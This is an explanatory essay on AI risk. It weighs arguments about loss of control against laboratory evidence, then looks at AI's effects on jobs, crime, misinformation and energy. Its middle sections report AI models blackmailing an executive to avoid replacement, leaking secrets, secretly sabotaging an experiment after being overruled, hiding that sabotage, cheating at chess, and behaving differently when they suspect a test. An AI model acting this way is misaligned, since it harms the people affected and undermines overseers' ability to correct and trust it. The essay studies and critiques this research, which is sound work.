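Some researchers have tried to measure the gap between the risk that people will tolerate and the risk that experts expect. In a survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) compares this expectation with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying.

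The article gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as 1 in 30 million and the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as between 2% and 12%. Dividing one by the other doesn't make sense, because the flight figure is a passenger's risk on one journey and the AI figure is the whole world's risk over about 75 years. Even with the lowest forecast, the division would give 600,000.

The figure of 4,000 seems to come from deaths per year. Noetel's range matches the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave 2.13% to an AI catastrophe and 0.38% to extinction from AI. Suppose that extinction kills 8 billion people and a lesser catastrophe kills a tenth of them. The expected number of deaths is then:

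0.0038 × 8 billion + (0.0213 − 0.0038) × 0.8 billion ≈ 44 million

Spread over 75 years, this comes to about 590,000 deaths a year. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, so the ratio is roughly 3,900. The article doesn't include its calculation, but this one also fits its image of five Dreamliners crashing every day.

If this reconstruction is right, both figures are in the same unit, deaths per year worldwide. But the 150 counts people who actually died, while the 590,000 is an average over possible futures, and the same forecasters give a 98% chance that no such catastrophe happens.

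The ratio also depends on how much people fly. An expected 590,000 deaths a year is an annual risk of about 1 in 13,500 for each person alive. Someone who takes 20 flights a year runs an annual risk of 1 in 1.5 million from flying, so for that person the ratio is about 110.

A larger problem is that it is unclear what the 94% meant. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as an aeroplane may be thinking of inspections, black boxes and investigators who publish what went wrong. Few people know the risk per flight, and preferring aviation standards is not the same as deciding to reject any risk above 1 in 30 million.

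The same survey contains a better measure, which, like the forecasts, is a probability of catastrophe. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. The typical Australian's limit is therefore around 1%, while the forecasts run from 2% to 12%, which is 2 to 12 times what people would accept. However, the experiment with odds showed that lay answers about such small chances are unreliable.

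Noetel describes the forecasters as people with proven records in prediction tournaments, which is true of the superforecasters who gave the 2%. But the 12% came from AI experts, whom the institute recruited for their knowledge of the subject. If one trusts the superforecasters, the shortfall is about twofold. Even then, 80% of the Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

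## Arguments and laboratory tests on losing control of AI

Anyone who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity needs some account of how that would happen. In the technical account, a very capable system pursues a goal that its makers specified badly, and people come to harm because they are in its way. This differs from the popular account, in which a machine becomes conscious, turns hostile and attacks.

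The technical argument doesn't assume that an AI system is conscious or malicious. A chess program protects its king without feeling anything, because it picks moves that lead to high-scoring positions and a lost king scores badly. In this argument, a system has a "goal" if it consistently chooses actions that bring about some result, and finds another way when the first one fails. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example by Stuart Russell in which a future system is ordered to cure cancer as fast as possible. Without hating anyone, the system gives tumours to every living person because that is the quickest way to run the drug trials.

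### Five premises

The list below condenses and rearranges a version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

1. AI systems become more capable than people at activities that bring power, such as research, planning and hacking.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals that their makers intended.
3. Systems with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off (instrumental convergence).
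4. Competition pushes companies and governments to use such systems before they know that the systems are safe.
5. When a system then acts against people's interests, they fail to correct or stop it.

This route to catastrophe needs all five premises, so people can differ fivefold on its overall probability without disagreeing fundamentally about any one premise. If each premise has a 55% probability, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a probability of about 5%, the median answer of AI researchers in 2023. At 76% each, it comes to about 25%, the median answer of existential-risk specialists in 2026. Few respondents will have worked out their answers this way, and a disaster could take another route.

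### Capability

AI has repeatedly passed milestones sooner than superforecasters expected, which supports the first premise. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that many such milestones are exams, which test what language models do best. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but practising law takes skills that are much harder to measure. They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

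The complaint about benchmarks is somewhat weaker now that an AI-assisted proof has settled the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, since that problem was not an exam question. The prediction about persuasion matters more. A system that can't persuade people to hand over power has to get it some other way, such as by hacking or by being so useful that people hand it over unasked.

### Whether training gives the intended goals

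Developers can't write down everything they care about, so they reward a system for something they can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting points. Because the score rewarded hitting targets, the agent circled one area indefinitely, hitting the same ones, and never went on to the finish line.

Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but doubts that they grow into catastrophes. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if a system gives far too little weight to people losing all their power, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs their loss. The best-known failures also come from simple agents that couldn't understand an instruction. When Thorstad gave Russell's cancer task to the language model GPT-4o and asked about infecting everyone, it refused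 and gave sensible moral reasons. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* similarly argues that language models learn from human text and behave in fairly human ways, which casts doubt on the older assumption that high intelligence could come with any goal at all.

But a model can recognise that an action is wrong and still take it. In the 2025 tests described in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then blackmailed someone. Human-like behaviour is not entirely reassuring either, since humans also blackmail people. The tests therefore answer Thorstad's point about understanding, but not the point about degree, because threatening one executive is far less serious than disempowering humanity.

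### Instrumental convergence

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's short version of the third premise, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Money, information and computing power would also help with most goals.

Suppose, as a toy example, that a machine can end up switched off or in one of three other states, which it can reach only by staying on. An observer who knows nothing about the machine's preferences should treat each of the four states as equally likely to be its favourite, which gives a 75% chance that it does best by staying on. With 99 reachable states instead of three, the chance is 99%. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves a far more general result of this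 kind. It treats power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and shows that in many environments the best strategy for most randomly chosen goals leads towards states that give the machine more power.

Developers don't choose goals at random, though, and the step from "useful" to "dangerous" is longer than it looks. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent to achieve many different goals.
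- Many intelligent agents would actually pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The toy example supports only the first claim. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the law also matter. An AI system with several goals might hold back in the same way.

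Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the premise that an agent will seek power by default, assuming it always picks the option with the best expected result. But options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. If one choice brings money and another brings votes, the better one depends on what the agent wants. The theory therefore predicts little about many ordinary decisions. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal.

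This makes the premise weakest for today's office assistants and strongest for systems that nobody can test yet. Even if absolute power would be useful to those systems, they might not accept the harm involved in getting it. That depends on how well their training went, so the third premise gives the argument little support without the second.

### Competition

In September 2026 the heads of rival AI companies agreed that development should slow down. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that agreeing might not be enough, because the companies seem to see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma in which each might prefer a slower race but none wants to slow down alone and let the others take advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares at valuations of more than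 a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week of the announcement.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut corners on safety are an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat, meatpacking and aviation companies competed this way until regulators made them bear the costs of poor safety. Careful firms can also win, as when the self-driving company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

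These are good precedents for products that fail in small and visible ways. Many steamboat boilers exploded before the rules improved, but a society that permanently lost control of AI could not write better rules afterwards. The essay also leaves out military AI, where secrecy makes outside regulation hardest. The fourth premise is stronger there than in the chatbot market.

### Correction

A system with a reason to stay on also has a reason to hide anything that might get it switched off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that punishing a system for seeking power could backfire. Gaining power often helps with a task, so training may reward the attempts that nobody notices and teach the system to hide them.

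Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can control a system without trusting its goals. Engineers can give the system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a limit. Simpler, more reliable systems can monitor the capable ones. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote in 2025 that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

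Designing the controls may be easier than getting companies to keep them. An agent that needs permission for everything saves little work, so its users are tempted to loosen the limits. Monitoring helps, but Anthropic concedes that the reasoning a model writes out may not reflect what produced its behaviour. These controls would also do little against the passive form of losing control, in which people can switch the system off but don't want to.

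Experts' views on this premise tend to go with their other views about AI. Field found one cluster of experts who saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always turn off, and another who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop drives of its own.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several companies in fictional office scenarios. Each model played "Alex", an agent that could read and send a company's email. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace Alex later that day. In the main version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, while the company was moving towards a more global outlook. A separate scenario, set at a military contractor, gave the model an opportunity to leak secret blueprints to a competitor. The table gives results for six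 of the models, with 100 runs in each version.

| Model | Blackmail, with a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail, with the threat only | Leaking secrets, with a conflicting goal only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

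When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone and the only leak came in one of 100 runs of one model, so the behaviour was a response to the situation. But self-preservation wasn't always the reason. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed Kyle to save itself when it had no goal to defend, but when it had a goal and a guarantee that it wouldn't be replaced, it leaked the blueprints almost every time.

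Explicitly instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In an even less realistic version of the test, most of the models for which Anthropic reported results would cancel an emergency call and leave the executive to die.

The researchers had ruled out the ethical alternatives by implying that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board was out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. They also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more. The affair was one of the few interesting details in the inbox, which may have led the models to treat it as something they were meant to use. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

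Some models may have treated the scenario as a story. To examine this, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This could mean that the tests understate the danger. But across all the runs in which it gave an opinion, the rate works out at about 19%, compared with at least 86% without the question. Such a large change from one extra paragraph in the prompt is a good reason not to treat 96% as a fixed property of the model.

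### Why the models did it, and whether they stopped

Anthropic's researchers later traced much of the behaviour to a gap in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat that didn't involve using tools such as email. In an unfamiliar role, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about disobedient machines. In a related sabotage test, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

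If this explanation is right, the blackmail is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it first appears, because the models may have been continuing a familiar plot more than working out how to survive. The blackmail is still evidence for the second premise, since the developers didn't intend to teach the models to do either.

They first trained a model on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but this lowered the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well, even though these conversations were very different from the tests.

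According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. This is real progress against the second premise, but a perfect score on a known test can mean that a model has only learned to pass that test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a near-zero blackmail rate after training on scenarios similar to the test, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models trained in other ways.

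Newer tests still find failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had twelve models work as research agents in simulated AI laboratories. Each was supposed to help with an experiment after its managers had overruled its objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. One other model interfered secretly once. The remaining ten never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though several often interfered openly.

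With only twenty runs per model, a model that never secretly sabotaged the work could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more than any other model. Secret sabotage was about as common in those runs (7 of 12) as in the rest (4 of 8), so suspicion of a test doesn't obviously explain the sabotage.

An AI can also fail by obeying. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a suspicious $35,000 payment from investors. In a second run of the same simulation it refused to send the misleading notice, and in a third it leaked information to warn the victims after the founder had told it to stop. A rule such as "always do what the user wants" would have prevented the leak but made the fraud easier.

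### What a contrived scenario can show

A laboratory test can show that a model is able to do something and will do it under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions occur outside the laboratory. Crash tests have the same limit, since they show what a collision would do to passengers without measuring how often drivers crash.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, criticises research on AI "scheming" more broadly. It compares this research with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Similarly, a story about GPT-4 hiring a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lying to them became famous, but few people who repeated it mentioned that a researcher had suggested the website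 and done the browsing.

They also ask for comparisons with mundane choices. If a model sometimes keeps running when given conflicting instructions about shutting down, researchers should check whether it also wavers when given conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to choose. If it does, the result reflects confusion over instructions and not a drive to survive. The definition of cheating matters as well. In one study of chess, the model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games against a stronger program, which clearly counts as cheating. But the same study also counted some unexpected moves as hacks, and these may just have been bad moves.

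The blackmail tests meet part of this standard, because they had a control condition and reported rates. They are more vulnerable to another objection by Summerfield and colleagues, who compare a language model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly may be gentle at home. This objection is stronger as a point about what the model "really" wants than as one about safety, because a model that plays a villain while connected to a company's email still sends real messages.

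Cases outside the laboratory now exist. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code, in an attempt to get the decision reversed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a more serious incident, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. These events make it harder to dismiss the tests as contrived, but people regained control in both cases, so neither demonstrates the fifth premise.

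### AI as normal technology

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they mean that people should understand and govern it as they do other powerful technologies, not as if it were a new species. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

They first argue that inventions take a long time to have their effects. Someone has to turn a new model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change around it. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Harm from AI also comes mainly from its use, so people can intervene at each stage. Even an AI that improved its own design couldn't remove obstacles such as laws, habits and the slowness of experiments on people.

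Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. Modern humans have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more control over the world, because they have better tools. On this view AI is another tool, so an AI system should be compared with people who use AI, not with people who lack it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep a capable system from becoming powerful, whereas those who fear superintelligence mostly try to make a powerful system safe.

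The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the world's resources into paperclips because making them is its only goal, shows the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would put such a system in charge of anything. They argue that if a robot robbed a shop when sent to get paperclips, its owner would stop using it at once. Systems have to prove reliable in small tasks before people give them large ones.

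That argument is persuasive about a machine that takes instructions too literally, but less so about one that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that better AI also helps to detect it. But promoting AI gradually works only if its behaviour in low-stakes jobs predicts its behaviour in high-stakes ones. The gap between 6.5% and 55.1% in the blackmail test is a reason to think it may not.

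They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could reveal whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison partly works against them, because nobody ignored the asteroid when the estimate was 2%, and because astronomers had a well-tested theory of orbits, while AI researchers have no comparable theory.

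Other critics attack the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual arrival doesn't prove that AI will end up resembling earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe seems to include machines that can replace people in much of what they do, and that this would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, writing in *AI as Normal Technology* that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology". They also say they don't know what comes after the world they describe.

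Their argument about slow adoption has held up better than their view of the technology. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but a year later the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown because they believed it was near. The argument that obstacles in the outside world slow adoption still applies, at least to products that need customers and permits. It applies less to failures like the Hugging Face incident, in which agents inside a developer's own tests got out before anyone had decided to deploy them.

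### Which fears fit the argument

The technical argument supports the common worry that AI will act on its own to harm people. It also supports the fears that a system might resist being switched off or hide what it is doing, and that companies might keep developing AI despite their own warnings. Laboratory tests have produced small versions of the three AI behaviours. The further claim that such behaviour could end humanity rests on argument, and the weakest part of that argument is that a system would pursue power without limit.

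The idea that machines will wake up, hate people and send armies of robots against them comes from fiction. So does the idea that they must revolt in a single moment, since people could also lose control gradually. Films can be falsely reassuring too, because the hero usually manages to shut the machine down. Fiction may even have influenced the laboratory evidence, if Claude learned from stories how a threatened machine behaves.

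AI could be dangerous even if it never goes rogue as it does in films. Nielsen (2025), in a talk on why experts disagree about existential risk, argued that many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly stop considering the danger. Very capable AI would also make dangerous technologies easier to create, even if it did exactly what its users asked.

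## What AI in use shows about jobs, crime, false information and data centres

The fear of losing control of AI is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. Other common fears concern AI that people already use, so they can be partly checked against payrolls, crime reports and electricity figures. Records from 2025 and 2026 best support the fear of AI-assisted crime, and support fears about jobs, false information and data centres only in part.

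### Jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. It is too early to test that forecast, but records can show whether AI has already put many people out of work or kept them from finding it. Young workers are the obvious group to check, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

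The most detailed data come from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses its monthly records to track employment by age and occupation. The paper ranks occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work generative AI could do or speed up. Software engineering and customer service rank high.

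Their update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026), which runs to June 2026, found no economy-wide loss of jobs linked to AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

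The 19% is a shortfall relative to less exposed occupations, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. Suppose two occupations each employed 100 young workers in 2022, and the less exposed one has since grown to 110. A 19% shortfall puts the more exposed one at 89, which is 11 fewer than it started with and 21 fewer than if it had kept pace. The shortfall seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer people, not from dismissing more.

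AI's effect on jobs is hard to separate from that of the business cycle because ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly and technology companies were starting to lay off staff they had hired during the pandemic. When firms stop hiring for any reason, people looking for their first job suffer most.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to address this problem by comparing workers within the same firm. If poor sales make a company freeze recruitment, it should hire fewer junior programmers and fewer junior warehouse staff, so a gap between the two groups needs some other explanation. Using this method, the 2025 version of the paper found a 16% relative decline in employment for young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

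A firm might still cut programmers first when credit is expensive, because their projects take years to pay off. So the team repeated the analysis without technology firms and computer occupations, and adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap remained, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. Interest rates alone also wouldn't explain why employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and held steady or grew where they use it more as an aid.

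The researchers also list good reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In the newest data, the estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring also depend more on how the researchers set up the model. This last problem is the most serious, because the comparison within firms was the main evidence against the business cycle as the explanation. The team says it can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

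Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They compared changes in unemployment between the groups so that a general slowdown that hit all of them equally would cancel out. The result held when they added people outside the official count who said they wanted a job.

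Both American results can be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't counted in an occupation exposed to AI, but isn't unemployed either. Recent graduates are also a small part of any household survey, so a modest rise in their unemployment could easily go undetected.

France has a similar pattern. According to *Generative AI*, an analysis by the French central bank, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts have ended too, and firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment. The fall in hiring may therefore overstate the loss of work. When fewer people leave their jobs, employers have fewer places to fill, with or without AI.

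Workers' own reports suggest that few have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9% credited AI with a promotion or similar advance and 6% had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI. In a workforce of roughly 160 million, 3% would still be almost 5 million people. Sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere between 2% and 4%.

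These answers are weak evidence about causes. An employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or blame the budget for cuts that AI made possible. The question also covers only lost jobs, so it misses the reduced hiring that the payroll data point to.

The evidence therefore does not show mass job loss from AI. It partly supports the narrower fear that AI makes it harder for young people to start a career in exposed occupations, since the gap is large and AI is a plausible cause of some of it. Marta, the invented bookkeeper, works in an exposed occupation, but if she has long experience, the school-leaver who would have become her assistant has more to fear so far than she does.

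### Crime

The fear about crime is that AI lets criminals attack or defraud more people than they otherwise could. On 24 November 2026 three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the attackers use software originally made for "red teams", testers who break into an organisation's systems to find weak points. The software directs an AI model through an attack, and criminals combine it with cheap open models or with access to models from illegal resellers.

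Such a system examines everything an organisation has connected to the internet and tries to exploit whatever it finds, in quick succession. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The criminal named the target and asked the model for a way in, without saying where to look. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it insert its own commands into a database.

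The NCSC officials stressed that none of the weaknesses were new. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that they also thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The changes were in speed, persistence and cost. The officials wrote that good security practice can prevent nearly everything they had seen.

That is reassuring for organisations that follow good practice, but many don't. Unmaintained systems have accumulated over decades, and a criminal who once had time to test ten companies can now test thousands. Attacks at this speed also leave many traces, which helps defenders but may bias the record, because slow and careful intruders are less likely to be counted. And "marked rise" is a judgement by well-placed officials rather than a rate that can be compared with last year's.

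Fraud has better numbers. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online crime.

| 2025 | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Average loss | $20,699 | $39,946 | |
| Losses to investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |

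The average loss is almost twice as high in the AI-related complaints, largely because a larger share of them involve investment fraud. This is by far the costliest common type of fraud, and it makes up about 19% of the AI-related complaints compared with 7% of all complaints. Without it, the average loss is about $14,500 in the AI-related complaints and $13,100 in all complaints, so the overall gap doesn't show that AI makes a fraud twice as profitable. Criminals seem to use AI most in frauds where the sums are already large, for instance to hold thousands of different conversations with potential investors or to fake a celebrity's endorsement.

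Scams that clone the voice of a relative in trouble are probably the most frightening use of AI in fraud, but they account for little of the reported losses. Victims of these "distress" scams reported losing just over $5 million.

The FBI's figures for complaints and losses could both be far too low. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) reports a survey of 5,173 adults in which 12% of the scams they described involved AI or a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or voice). Only 13% of all the scams had been reported to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer complaints, or to federal law enforcement. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026) gives Gallup's estimate of total losses in 2025 as $68 billion. If scams with AI cost victims as much on average as other scams, they would account for about $8 billion of this, nine times the FBI's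 figure for losses.

The share is 12% in Gallup's survey and 2.2% in the FBI's figures. Gallup asked directly whether AI played a part, while the FBI seems to have counted complaints that mentioned it. People give an answer more often when prompted, as in opinion polls. Under-reporting doesn't explain the difference. Victims can also be wrong in either direction, since they may miss a good fake or mistake a clumsy email for a chatbot's work.

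AI-related losses are a small part of all investment losses, and the FBI argues from this that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But the share would also be small if most of these frauds didn't use AI. The bureau did not track AI as a category in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to help decide between the two explanations. Investment fraud was a huge business before chatbots, so criminals would have taken some of the $632 million in "AI-related" losses even if they had written their own messages.

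Even so, the evidence supports the fear of AI-assisted crime. Security officials and investigators have seen criminals use AI at scale, and victims have lost at least hundreds of millions of dollars to frauds that involved AI. How much crime AI has added remains unknown.

### False information

The political fear is that realistic fakes will mislead enough voters to change an election. The 2024 elections were the first large test, and researchers found fewer effective fakes than many had expected. The Alan Turing Institute in London identified 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation in that year's British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. It found no evidence that they changed a result.

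Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, examined 78 political uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had collected in 2024. They found no intention to deceive in half of them. For the deceptive ones, they argued that forgers could have made something similar cheaply without AI. A video with a false caption can also mislead people, particularly those who already want to believe it.

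A few fakes were plainly meant to keep people from voting. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Nobody knows how many of them stayed at home because of the call.

Counts of viral fakes leave out private messages, and they can't measure a slow loss of trust in genuine recordings. The tools for making fakes have also improved a great deal since 2024. The American midterm elections of November 2026 are a better test, but they are too recent for a thorough study of how fakes affected them.

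Chatbots can misinform voters without anyone intending it. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit group Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14% of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Such errors can do more direct damage than a fake video, because someone who goes to the wrong place or misses a deadline may lose their vote, whatever they think of the candidates.

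Results for individual chatbots varied widely around the average. About one in three answers from Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged only 7% or 8%. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

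According to a Pew survey that McQue cites, about half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, search for information with them. A high error rate could therefore affect many people. But the test did not measure how the answers affected voters. Some people will have checked with an election office, and some of the outdated answers may have made no practical difference. To judge the chatbots fairly, we would also need the error rate of whatever people would have used instead, such as a search engine or a neighbour.

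Evidence partly supports the fear of false information. Chatbots give voters wrong facts and fakes circulate, but researchers haven't shown that either has changed the outcome of a national election.

### Data centres

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store data and run programs, including AI models. People fear that data centres will use up the country's electricity and water, and that one nearby will raise their bills. These fears need separate answers, because data centres that use a small share of a country's electricity or water can still use a very large share of the local supply.

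The US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. That was 4.4% of the country's consumption and three times as much as they used in 2014. The laboratory projected that their share would reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

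The American figure is an estimate based largely on how many machines companies had bought, because few operators publish how much electricity they use. It also includes electricity used by computers that handle email, films and bank records, so AI's share was smaller. But AI accounts for much of the projected growth.

People often argue about this by quoting the electricity that one question to a chatbot uses. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a microwave oven uses in one second. OpenAI had said a month earlier that Americans sent ChatGPT about 330 million prompts a day. Assuming that the two chatbots use similar amounts, the national share follows in three steps:

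- 330 million prompts × 0.24 Wh = about 79 megawatt-hours a day
- 79 megawatt-hours × 365 days = about 0.029 TWh a year
- 0.029 TWh ÷ 4,000 TWh of national consumption = about 0.0007%

Even ten times as many prompts, each using ten times the electricity, would come to only 0.07%. So a person who gives up chatbots to save electricity will save very little. But the calculation doesn't show that AI as a whole uses little, because it leaves out the training of models, the making of images and video, and agents that work for hours on one request. Companies build power-hungry data centres for more than answering short questions. For judging the fear about national supply, the total electricity used by whole data centres is much better evidence than a figure for one prompt.

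Water use looks even less alarming in national terms. The Berkeley researchers estimated that American data centres used about 66 billion litres for cooling in 2023, or 180 million litres a day. The US Geological Survey estimated that Americans took about 1.2 trillion litres a day from rivers, lakes and wells in 2015, so the data centres' share would be around 0.015%. This comparison understates their effect a little, because cooling water mostly evaporates while much of the water that other users take flows back. It also leaves out the power stations that supplied the data centres, which used about twelve times as much water as the cooling did.

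Data centres can use a large share of an area's water or electricity. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. That was before the chatbot boom, so the figure is evidence about data centres in general rather than AI. Ireland's statistics office found from meter readings that data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015.

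How data centres affect electricity bills depends on whether a region has power to spare. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The grid's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the auction for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. That is about $140 per person in the region, though businesses pay part of it. The figure included forecast demand, so households began paying for data centres that companies had not yet built.

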